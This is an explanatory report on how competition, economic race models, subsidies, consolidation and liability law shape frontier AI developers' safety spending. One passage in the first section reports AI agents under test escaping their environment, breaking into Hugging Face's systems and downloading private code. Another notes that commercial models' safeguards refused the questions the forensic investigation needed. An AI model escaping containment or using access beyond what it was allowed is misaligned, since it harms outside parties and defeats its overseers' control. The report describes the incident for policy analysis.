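# Market rules and incentives for AI safety and how they shape developers' competition and share its costs

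## Why competing developers may spend too little on safety

Market incentives for AI safety are the rules, payments and agreements that change what an AI company gains or loses by being careful. A court can make the company pay for harm it has caused. An insurer can charge it more for taking risks, a government can tax the risk or pay for safety work, and companies can agree to share that work or to slow down together. Other industries tried most of these measures long before anyone proposed them for AI. This report discusses them as applied to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

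The case for market rules and incentives rests on the claim that developers competing for the same customers will spend less on safety than the public would want, and perhaps less than the developers themselves would want. The second possibility is surprising, since any developer is free to spend more.

### What safety costs and who bears it

A developer's safety cost is everything it gives up to make a system safer. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, count direct spending, lost time, weaker performance and lucrative products that a company declines to build. For a frontier developer it comes to roughly this:

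- Testing takes staff, data and often outside specialists. The developer pays, and recovers the money only if customers will pay more for a tested product.
- Security guards a model against theft and misuse. The developer pays here too, though much of the benefit goes to the people a thief or a criminal would have harmed.
- Safety research looks for ways to make models behave as intended. When the developer publishes the results, its rivals get them for nothing.
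- Computing power that runs safety experiments or screens users' requests cannot train the next model. Customers may notice this as slower or dearer service.
- A delayed release costs the developer sales and possibly its lead, and customers go without the product in the meantime.
- Refused customers take their money elsewhere. Some of them had legitimate uses, so they lose something as well.

Delay probably matters most, and how much it matters depends on how much a company gains by being first. Askell and colleagues list the usual advantages of being first. An early company can keep its methods secret, make it awkward for users to switch, and get scarce chips, data and researchers before anyone else. They also concede that latecomers have advantages, such as being able to copy the leader's research, and that some economists think these often outweigh the advantages of being first. They explicitly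 analyze the more pessimistic case, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. If the advantage is small, much of what follows carries less weight.

### Harm to outsiders, and work that everyone can use

An external cost is harm that falls on people other than the firm causing it and that firm's customers. A car with bad brakes, for example, endangers pedestrians as well as its driver. Drivers who worry about the brakes can buy a different car, which reduces the manufacturer's sales, but pedestrians' worries don't affect sales.

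In July 2026, an OpenAI test imposed an external cost on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, with some of their safeguards turned down. The agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reported that they downloaded private code, and that OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data, products or services. According to The Indian Express (2026), in *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation*, Hugging Face had to contain the intrusion and rebuild the machines involved. It used a freely downloadable Chinese model for part of the investigation because the safeguards on commercial models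 usually block the questions such work requires. Hugging Face therefore also bore a safety cost as a customer refused by commercial developers.

Safety research raises a different problem. A published method for detecting deceptive models is a good example of a public good, which people can use without paying for it and which one person's use does not use up. Suppose the method costs 6 to develop and is worth 4 to each of five developers. Together they would gain 20 by spending 6, but any one of them paying for it alone would lose 2, so each waits for another to do the work, which economists call free riding.

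### Two developers in numbers

Both problems can produce a collective action problem, which Askell and colleagues define as a situation where everyone would do better if all cooperated, yet each believes it is in its own interest not to. A hypothetical example shows how careful companies could end up in one.

Two developers compete for a market worth 100. Each chooses to be careful, which costs 10, or fast, which costs nothing. If both choose the same, they split the market evenly. If only one is careful, it releases later and gets 30, while the fast one gets 70. Each fast developer also creates a risk of accidents, which causes an average loss of 12 for each developer and 30 for outsiders. Both developers lose because an accident at one also brings distrust and tighter rules for the other.

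| | Firm B careful | Firm B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A careful** | A 40, B 40 | A 8, B 58 |
| **Firm A fast** | A 58, B 8 | A 26, B 26 |

If B is careful, A earns 40 by being careful and 58 by being fast. If B is fast, A earns 8 by being careful and 26 by being fast. Being fast earns A 18 more in both cases: it saves 10, wins 20 of the market and costs A 12 in accidents. B makes the same calculation, so both choose to be fast and earn 26 each, although they would earn 40 each if both were careful. Economists call this outcome an equilibrium because neither firm can earn more by changing its choice alone. Outsiders lose 60, which is more than the 52 the two firms earn together.

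This is a race to the bottom, in which each firm cuts safety because its rival does or might. A price war traps sellers in the same way, but the public benefits from the lower prices, which is why antitrust law bars sellers from agreeing to end it.

The next table gives one firm's earnings under different rules.

| Rule | Both careful | Careful, rival fast | Fast, rival careful | Both fast | Better choice |
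|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 8 | 58 | 26 | Fast |
| Fine of 20 for being fast | 40 | 8 | 38 | 6 | Careful |
| Government pays the whole safety cost of 10 | 50 | 18 | 58 | 26 | Fast |
| Firms split all safety spending | 40 | 13 | 53 | 26 | Fast |
| Firms split spending, and shared tests cut the lost market share from 20 to 5 | 40 | 28 | 38 | 26 | Careful |

A fine deters the firms in this example once it exceeds 18, the gain from speed, which is less than the harm of 30 to outsiders. If the regulator catches only half of the offenders, the fine has to exceed 36. When the fine deters both firms, neither pays it, and both earn more than they did without it. A company may therefore ask for rules that bind it, as Microsoft did in 2018 for facial recognition.

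Sharing the cost of safety changes the outcome only if it also saves time. Even if the government pays the full cost, the careful firm still loses a fifth of the market by entering it late.

### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell and colleagues name five factors that make a company more willing to be careful, and four of them correspond to the payoffs in the first table. High shared upside raises the 40 that both firms earn when both are careful. Low exposure raises the 8 that a careful firm earns when its rival does not follow. Low advantage lowers the 58 that a firm earns by exploiting a careful rival, and shared downside lowers the 26 that both earn in a race. The fine of 20 reduces both the 58 and the 26.

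The remaining factor is trust, the probability a firm puts on its rival being careful. In the first table trust is useless, because speed pays 18 more whatever the rival does. It starts to matter once the best choice depends on the rival. Suppose the regulator fines only a firm that falls below its rival's standard. Being fast against a careful rival now earns 38, less than 40, while being fast against a fast rival still earns 26, more than 8. If *p* is the probability that the rival is careful, care pays when

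40*p* + 8(1 − *p*) > 38*p* + 26(1 − *p*),

which works out at *p* above 0.9. Two firms that are each 95 percent sure of the other will both be careful, and two that are each 80 percent sure will both race, with the same fine and the same market.

Unlike the players in this single-round game, real developers can be more or less careful, can underinvest without meaning to, and often cannot tell what a rival is doing. They also compete repeatedly, which gives each a reason to build a good record and to punish a rival that cheats. For this reason, Askell and colleagues think the single-round game is too pessimistic, but they add that very rapid AI progress would make real competition more like a single round. The problem is worse when rivals are close, a conclusion already drawn from a formal model of AI races in 2016.

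### Why the ordinary incentives may be weaker for AI

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is probably because three incentives have raised the minimum level of safety in such established industries. Customers avoid dangerous products or pay less for them, liability law makes companies pay for harm, and regulation forbids some risks and punishes others.

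Each has a weakness when it comes to AI. Customers can reward safety only if they can see it, and they are no better able to inspect a large AI model than the software in an airliner. Developers also have trouble assessing a model's safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that researchers still cannot give firm numerical assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Customers could learn from accidents, but this works poorly when the accidents are irreversible.

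Liability works only if victims can identify who harmed them and that party can pay. If AI-generated material makes people trust online sources less, it is hard to say which company owes what to whom. Bengio and colleagues point out that responsibility for a single harm may be spread over the developer, the company that built an application on the model, the business that deployed it and the user. A disaster could also cost more than any developer or insurer is able to pay.

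Regulators have to understand a technology that changes faster than legislation does, and companies can move to countries with looser rules. The 2019 argument is most out of date on regulation. Askell and colleagues found little law aimed at AI, but California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Publishing a plan costs much less than delaying a product, so the new duties may not change developers' incentives much.

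### Evidence that the pressure is real

The argument so far is mostly theoretical, but Bengio and colleagues treat the problem as a present one. They argue that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. In their view, governments that regard AI as a strategic asset face a similar dilemma. But their work synthesizes other people's research and does not measure how much competition has reduced safety work.

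People inside the companies describe the same pressure. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. According to the statement, each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who are about as well placed as anyone to judge that pressure. But they also have an interest in this explanation, because it blames haste on the market rather than on their own decisions. The statement also gives no example of a company skipping a test.

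In February 2026, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had published since 2023 to set out the safeguards it would need as its models grew more capable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the old version committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The new version dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

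Under the commitment that replaced the pledge, Anthropic looks very much like a firm playing the trust game above. It now promises to delay a highly capable model as needed in only two situations: when it has clear evidence that it holds a significant lead, or when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained.

This is good evidence that a developer expects safety measures to put it at a disadvantage when its rivals do not match them. It is weaker evidence that competition has already forced a developer to be careless, because Anthropic says the situation it fears has not yet arisen. Williams and Freund note that the old policy already had an escape clause in case competitors did not keep up, and that Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place. In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) blamed not only competition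 but also tests that could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and security standards that no company could meet without government help.

An earlier episode fits the theory but is weaker evidence for it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all developers to stop training their largest models for six months. Felstead (2026) observes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no developer did, and argues that none could be confident the others would follow. That may be right, but a developer that saw no need for a pause would also have kept training.

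### Evidence on the other side

Some safety work pays for itself. Anthropic reports that it introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first. This is closer to a race to the top. In the table's example, if care cost 5 in money and 5 in market share, both firms would choose it without any rule, since each would lose 12 from its own accidents by being fast. Anthropic worries about later safeguards, which it expects to cost far more.

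Buyers also give developers a reason to invest in safety. A business that hands its accounts to an AI agent wants one that follows instructions, and Askell and colleagues expect safer systems to command higher prices for reasons like this. They draw on the general economics of product safety rather than on AI sales, so the size of the effect is unknown. It should be strongest when the buyer is at risk. The same business has much less reason to pay extra for an agent that will not damage a stranger's systems.

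A developer that harms strangers can still suffer for it through its reputation. AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) describes an interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company paused its own testing after the Hugging Face incident while it improved the isolation of its test environments. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI was tightening its controls even where this slowed research. The incident therefore hurt OpenAI too, by causing delays that matter in a race with other developers.

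It did so under favourable conditions, though. The victim, Hugging Face, was a technology company with the skill to investigate. Metz's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* recounts that the company publicly reported an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side three days later. A victim without that expertise might never have noticed the break-in, let alone traced it to an AI developer.

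## What economic models say about competition and safety

Several economists studied in 2026 whether adding more developers makes AI less safe, which the two-developer example above cannot show. They reached different answers, mostly because they started from different assumptions. An extra competitor usually adds risk if AI is a race for one large prize, but competition can raise a company's safety spending if accidents lose it business.

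### The first model of an AI race

The modelling began with Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who published a model of an AI race in 2016. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) describe it in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Each team starts with a given capability and chooses a level of safety. Safety slows the team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest performance wins and builds the system. The winner's level of safety is the probability that the system works. If it doesn't work, it causes a disaster that hits everyone.

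Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and its rival 0.5, and each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The weaker team drops safety altogether and performs at 0.5. The stronger team can choose a safety level of almost 0.3 and still win, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If the weaker team's capability were 0.75, the stronger team could choose a safety level of only 0.05, and the chance of disaster would be 95 percent. The exact percentages mean little, but they show that in this model disaster is more likely when rivals are close in capability.

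Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They also found that the danger can increase when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that learns its rival is just behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

Emery and colleagues traced the result about information to the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees a win. In their own model, where a lead only improves a team's odds, knowing the rival's capability often makes the race safer, because teams that discover a wide gap between them compete less hard. When they also dropped the assumption that only the winner's system can do harm, risk rose, partly because weaker teams cut more corners and partly because each team relied on the other's safety work. This change makes the model more like the present market, where developers sell their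 systems whether or not they are in the lead. But Emery and colleagues model only two competitors, so their results don't cover races among three or more.

### A toy race with any number of firms

The following model is only illustrative, but it can be solved for any number of firms. In it, *n* firms compete for a prize worth 1. Each firm has one unit of resources and puts *s* of it into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its speed divided by the total speed of all the firms. The winner's system fails with probability equal to the winner's *s*. If it fails, the winner gets no prize, and every firm, including the winner, loses λ.

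Suppose all the firms have chosen the same *s* and one of them considers going slightly faster.

- Its chance of winning rises by (*n* − 1)/(*n*²*s*) per unit of extra speed, and a win brings the prize with probability 1 − *s*. The gain is (*n* − 1)(1 − *s*)/(*n*²*s*).
- It would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases its system is now likelier to fail, which costs it the prize and λ. The loss is (1 + λ)/*n*.

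A win taken from a rival doesn't change the average chance of failure, since the rival was just as fast. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so (*n* − 1)(1 − *s*) = *ns*(1 + λ), which gives

*s* = (*n* − 1) / (*n* − 1 + *n*(1 + λ)).

Because the winner fails with probability *s*, this is also the risk of failure.

| Firms | Risk if λ = 1 | Risk if λ = 3 | Each firm's average result if λ = 1 |
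|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.17 | −0.14 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.18 | −0.24 |

Risk rises with the number of firms, but each new firm adds less than the one before. With λ = 1, the risk never exceeds one third, however many firms there are. The size of each firm's loss from failure matters more than the number of firms. Five firms that would each lose three times the prize take less risk than two firms that would each lose an amount equal to the prize. So a rule that increased developers' losses from failure could reduce risk more than merging five developers into two.

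In the last column, five firms each lose 0.14 on average and would be better off if the race had never started. But none of them wants to drop out, because a firm that put nothing into speed would lose 0.29. It would give up its chance of the prize and still suffer from its rivals' failures.

The toy race model is heavily simplified. λ covers only the firms' own losses, so the harm a failure does to anyone else has no effect on their choices. There is no penalty for delay, because some firm always wins, so firms that could make binding agreements would put everything into safety. The model also assumes that all the firms are equally capable and know the odds, and that the losers' systems are harmless.

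It also assumes that a firm's chance of winning is proportional to its speed. If the chance were proportional to the square root of speed instead, a firm twice as fast as a rival would be only 1.4 times as likely to win. Five firms would then take a risk of 0.17, which is less than the two firms in the table take.

### Fewer firms, slower firms or a public one

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a fuller version of this race, in which firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival, a drawback it doesn't have in the toy race.

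In some economic models, splitting the same pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. As a result, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

A firm can also expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. The authors think this may explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while investing billions.

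*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a harsher conclusion using real options theory, the mathematics of when to make an investment that can be postponed. It describes a "suicide region" where firms deploy as fast as they can at an expected loss, and where the size of the catastrophe does not affect their decision. Size matters a lot in the toy race because a firm's own haste adds to the danger there. In the "suicide region", a firm expects the same catastrophe whatever it does, so even a worse one gives it no reason to slow down. Liability can still deter it, because a court would charge the damages to the firm that deployed.

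Whether giving firms more resources makes them safer also depends on the critical number of firms. Extra resources per firm always bring AGI closer. They lower the risk of catastrophe in a market with fewer firms than the critical number, because firms spend part of the extra on safety, but they raise it in a larger market. A government that restricts computing power could therefore make a small market more dangerous. A regulator cannot tell whether the present market is above or below the critical number, because that number depends on things nobody has measured, such as how likely a catastrophe is.

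**Consolidation.** Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, illustrates the possible effect of having fewer competitors, starting from a scenario in which three racing developers have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance falls to 53 percent with two developers and rises to 81 percent with four. The 75 percent figure is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so only the direction and rough size of the changes are informative.

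Risk rises with the number of developers in both Gan's model and that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, though their assumptions differ. In Gan's model, each new developer brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. Gan also tries a version in which each new developer adds its own danger. Developers can then become less hasty as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case as the number goes from one to five, because more systems could go wrong.

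Consolidation would leave customers with higher prices and fewer products to choose from. Dziuda grants that competition often benefits consumers, and Gan leaves consumers out of the calculation. A market with two developers also creates a safety risk, because if banks and hospitals all rely on the same model, one flaw can disrupt them all at once. The models above include the danger of haste but not this risk, so they are likely to make consolidation look better than it is.

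**Commitment.** Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. Suppose two firms in the toy race have λ = 1 and a speed of 0.20 each. If one commits to 0.10, the other's best reply is to slow to about 0.15. The risk falls from 20 to 13 percent, and both firms gain. The committed firm's average result rises from 0.20 to 0.22, and its rival's rises from 0.20 to 0.38. The committed firm loses market share, and most of the benefit goes to its rival. It would do better still by quietly speeding up again to about 0.18, so the rival needs proof that it will keep its commitment.

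Gan is less hopeful about one developer acting alone. In that model, when one developer slows down slightly, its rivals may slow down, speed up or do nothing, depending on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving developer keeps. Even rivals that slow down only partly match the first developer's slowdown.

A government could instead enter the race itself with a project that puts safety first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can help under some conditions, by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to be more careful. UChicago Harris reports that Switzerland is pursuing a similar model.

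In the toy race, a public project's effect on risk depends largely on whether it replaces a private firm or joins as an extra competitor. If a project with a fixed speed of 0.10 joins two private firms, they speed up slightly, to 0.22, because they have one more rival. The overall risk stays at about 20 percent, whereas an ordinary third firm would raise it to 25 percent. If the project replaces one of the two firms, the risk falls to 13 percent, as it did with the committed firm. A public project may therefore reduce risk most when it keeps a private competitor out, for instance by hiring the scarce researchers that competitor would need. Taxpayers would have to keep funding the project, since it would have little chance of winning if it fell far behind.

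### Releasing too early or too late

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study a different decision, when to release an AI system. Two firms each choose whether to release now or wait one period. A firm that waits can test its system privately, but the test may miss a danger. A firm that releases learns whether its system is safe, because an unsafe system causes a catastrophe in its first period. After a catastrophe, the firm withdraws the system and pays damages, which may be less than the harm to society. A firm that releases a safe system before its rival keeps more than half of the market after the rival enters.

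In an example worked out from their formulas, a safe system earns 100 per period for whichever firm serves the market, and an unsafe one costs 100 in damages. The two firms' systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 55 percent chance that they are unsafe, and tests always reveal which. An untested release loses 10 on average in the first period, so the firms would jointly do best to wait.

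| Share the first firm keeps | Both wait, each gets | Releases alone | Waits while rival releases | Both release, each gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22.5 | 26 | 9 | 17.5 |
| 60% | 22.5 | 17 | 18 | 17.5 |

If the first firm to release keeps 80 percent of the market, each firm earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release early and get 17.5 each, although they would have got 22.5 each if both had waited. If the first firm keeps only 60 percent, waiting earns more, which removes the incentive to release early.

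Firms are more tempted to release early when their systems are similar. Being first helps most when the rival's system also turns out to be safe, since otherwise there is no rival to hold off, and similar systems are more likely to both be safe. If the risks in the 80 percent example were unrelated, a firm would gain by releasing early only if its rival did the same. It would then be stable for both firms to wait or for both to release early. Choi and colleagues describe the second, worse outcome as a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out", and find that it greatly widens the conditions under which firms release too soon.

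Poor tests can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the chance of danger is 60 percent, tests catch three unsafe systems in four, and the first firm keeps 60 percent of the market. If both firms release at once, each gets 10. But a firm that lets its rival go first learns from the rival's release whether the technology is safe, and gets 16, while the rival gets 4. So both wait and get about 7. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. As the technology becomes riskier, the market in their model typically moves from releasing too early to releasing too little, and finally to a point where no firm would release early even if the two could coordinate. Better testing can make either problem better or worse.

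"Insufficient" here refers to the firms' joint profit. An early release is an experiment that may also hurt people outside the firms. Choi and colleagues find that if the harm to society is large enough, and both periods count equally, society does best when both firms wait. Free riding would then protect the public, even though it lowers the firms' joint profit.

Choi and colleagues' model always has two firms, so it cannot be used to determine whether three would be worse. It also assumes that a firm can end a catastrophe by withdrawing its product, which would not help if thieves had copied the AI model. And the firms can only choose when to release, not how much to spend on making the system safe. The remedies Choi and colleagues suggest are a rule for setting liability, support for openly available models to weaken the advantage of being first, and wider access to computing power and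 data so that researchers try more varied methods. If fear of missing out is driving the race, they think a government may have to regulate releases directly.

### When customers notice accidents

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, describes a market where companies take business from rivals by being safer, rather than faster as in all the models above. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing companies, the deployers, which build it into their products. Tsoy's example is travel agencies with AI chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking damages the agency's reputation, so each agency wants a safer one.

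The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each deployer over the fee. The deployers add their own safety training and then compete for customers. More safety training reduces accidents, but each extra batch of training data helps less than the last.

In Tsoy's model, deployers spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its competitors. This raises its own profit but not the industry's, because the customers have only switched deployers. With five deployers whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), lower accident costs are worth 2.3 times as much to the deployer that achieves them as to the industry. With two deployers, the figure is 1.3.

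More competitors do not necessarily make AI safer, because competition also reduces each deployer's sales, which leaves it with less to protect. With one reasonable choice of parameters in Tsoy's formulas, going from two deployers to five lowers the level of safety each aims for by about 17 percent. The provider, however, has more reason to invest when it serves more deployers, because one improvement helps them all. Total safety can therefore fall as the first few competitors enter and rise once there are many.

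The provider may still spend too little on safety, because it recovers that spending only through fees, and bargaining gives it only part of what its work is worth to the deployers. Together, the deployers would pay more for a safer model, but each negotiates alone. A flat subscription gives the provider more reason to invest than a charge per unit of text.

Tsoy then compares several ways for a government to raise safety:

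| Measure | Effect on safety | Who bears the cost | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger fines for accidents | Raises it | Deployers, and the provider through lower fees | Companies adopt AI more slowly |
| Minimum standard for deployers' products | Raises it if the standard exceeds what they would choose | Deployers, with the provider doing part of the work | Deployers stop using the model |
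| Audit that holds the provider to a minimum | Raises it if the minimum exceeds what deployers already achieve | The provider | The provider leaves the market |
| Subsidy for safety work | Raises it if it goes to whoever is doing the extra work | Taxpayers | The money replaces private spending |

An audit with a low minimum makes the provider do safety work that the deployers would otherwise have done. The deployers cut their own safety spending to match, so the product is as safe as before. A modest subsidy to the provider has the same effect while the deployers are still investing. Fines avoid this problem by making accidents more expensive for the companies that have them, though Tsoy assumes that enforcement is perfect.

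More importantly, Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk. Its accidents are frequent and fairly small, and they hurt the company whose product caused them. The results apply to rude or unreliable chatbots, not to an AI system that helps someone make a weapon.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It argues that fierce competition should produce considerable safety spending for many types of accident, because safety work is hard to separate from work on product quality. It also argues that developers neglect catastrophic risks, citing a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. These stories are weak evidence of how common the practice is, but they are consistent with the theory.

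### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

The race models mostly assume that one winner takes the prize, that speed comes at the expense of safety, and that everyone knows the risk. Tsoy's travel agency example shows that speed and safety do not conflict for every kind of harm. The assumption of a single winner is also doubtful. In Gan's model, halving the effect of early arrival on a developer's chance of winning the commercial prize lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, slightly more than removing one of the three developers does. Making it easy for customers to switch developers could therefore reduce the risk about as much as a merger, while leaving customers more choice.

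In theory, if every developer published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, developers publish late and keep some research private, and publication also helps foreign rivals. The finding is therefore more useful as an explanation of what drives the race than as a plan for stopping it.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a different argument against the usual picture. In a prisoner's dilemma, such as the one in this report's first table, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does. The essay argues that this stops being true once the chance of catastrophe is high enough. It considers two sides that could build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The winner gains as much as the loser loses, but whoever builds first may lose control, which is a disaster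 for both. If neither builds, nothing changes.

Say that winning is worth 10, losing costs 10, and a disaster costs 90. One side's average results are then:

| | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only this side builds | 5 | −10 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only the rival builds | −14 | −26 |

If the chance of disaster is 5 percent, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by building whether or not its rival pauses. At 20 percent, a side that trusts its rival to pause would rather pause too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and otherwise settle for rabbits. Both sides pausing is stable, but so is both racing. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the chance of disaster passes the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and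 the loss from disaster, which here is 10/(10 + 90), or 10 percent. Several heads of AI companies have publicly put the chance at 10 percent or more, so by their own estimates an agreement might hold.

The higher the risk of disaster, the less a developer needs to trust its rival before pausing. With the numbers above and a 20 percent chance of disaster, a developer should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to do so. At 11 percent, just past the crossover, it would have to be about 90 percent sure. More competitors make a pause harder to justify. If a pause works only when everyone joins, a developer that is 95 percent sure that each of four independent rivals will pause is only 81 percent sure that all four will.

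*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report on rivalry between two countries, concludes, as the essay does, that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived costs exceed the advantage of being first. The more basic difference is that the report's model assumes exactly one country is certain to develop AGI, so the countries can choose only how carefully to proceed. The essay lets both sides stop and assumes that nothing happens if they do. Neither assumption quite fits frontier developers, who can pause, but give others more time to catch up the longer they do so.

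*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. The danger grows with the gap between the most capable system and the level that is safe. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, but restraint is, with the leader pausing until safety or its rival catches up. In between, either can happen. The firms need no regulator to enforce their restraint, but in the model they can see each other's progress. If a firm can hide its newest systems for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

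This analysis assumes that the firms agree on how large the danger is, but real developers do not. In the table above, a firm that puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent will race whatever its rival does. A rival that puts it at 20 percent will then race too, because its payoff is −18 if it races and −26 if it does not. The most optimistic developer therefore determines whether there is a race, and adding developers makes it more likely that one is optimistic enough to start one. If each developer independently has a one in five chance of being that optimistic, the chance that at least one is that optimistic is 36 percent with two developers and 67 percent with five.

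## Liability for harm done by AI systems

Liability law lets people who have suffered harm sue whoever caused it. Most of its effect on safety comes before anyone is hurt, because a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. In the earlier example of two competing developers, each firm earned 18 more by being fast than by being careful, but its speed cost outsiders 30. If courts made a fast firm pay outsiders that 30, each firm would earn 12 more by being careful, whatever its rival did, so both would be careful and neither would pay damages.

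This works only if victims usually win. If they recover less than 60 percent of their losses on average, expected damages fall below 18 and both firms race again. Deterrence also depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. A developer that puts the risk of an accident at 5 percent when it is really 20 percent will expect only a quarter of the damages it should. So liability has the least effect on the most optimistic developer, which is also the most likely to start a race.

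### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a developer pays for harm only if it skipped a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. Under strict liability, it pays even if it took every such precaution. US law already applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil explains that these activities are uncommon and can endanger others even when people take care. He wants the law to treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

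The legal economist Steven Shavell compared negligence and strict liability in 1980. Both rules can lead firms to take the right precautions, but only strict liability also makes them consider how much of the risky activity to do. Suppose a developer rents out AI agents, and each unmonitored agent does an average of 30 in harm to strangers. Monitoring costs 10 per agent and cuts the harm to 12. A court would consider skipping monitoring careless, since spending 10 prevents 18 of harm, so the developer monitors its agents under either rule. It pays for the remaining 12 of harm only under strict liability.

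| Agent earns | Developer's profit under negligence | Developer's profit under strict liability | Developer's and strangers' combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| 15 | 5 | −7 | −7 |

Under negligence, the developer rents out both kinds of agent, even though the second earns only 15, and monitoring it and the harm it still does cost 22 in total. Strangers bear the remaining harm, which costs 12. Under strict liability, the developer bears that cost and probably recovers some of it by charging customers more.

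Strict liability also rewards precautions that negligence law does not require. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that negligence requires only well-established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. If a new technique cost 4 per agent and cut the remaining harm from 12 to 5, a strictly liable developer would gain 3 by using it, while a developer liable only for negligence would lose the 4 it spent. Competition makes the problem worse. If every developer has skipped a safeguard to save time, a victim will struggle to show that a reasonable developer would have used it.

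Negligence liability can discourage companies from finding out what went wrong. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how some insurers responded to computer break-ins by providing lawyers, who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company because they wanted to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Such evidence matters less under strict liability, because the company pays whether or not it was negligent.

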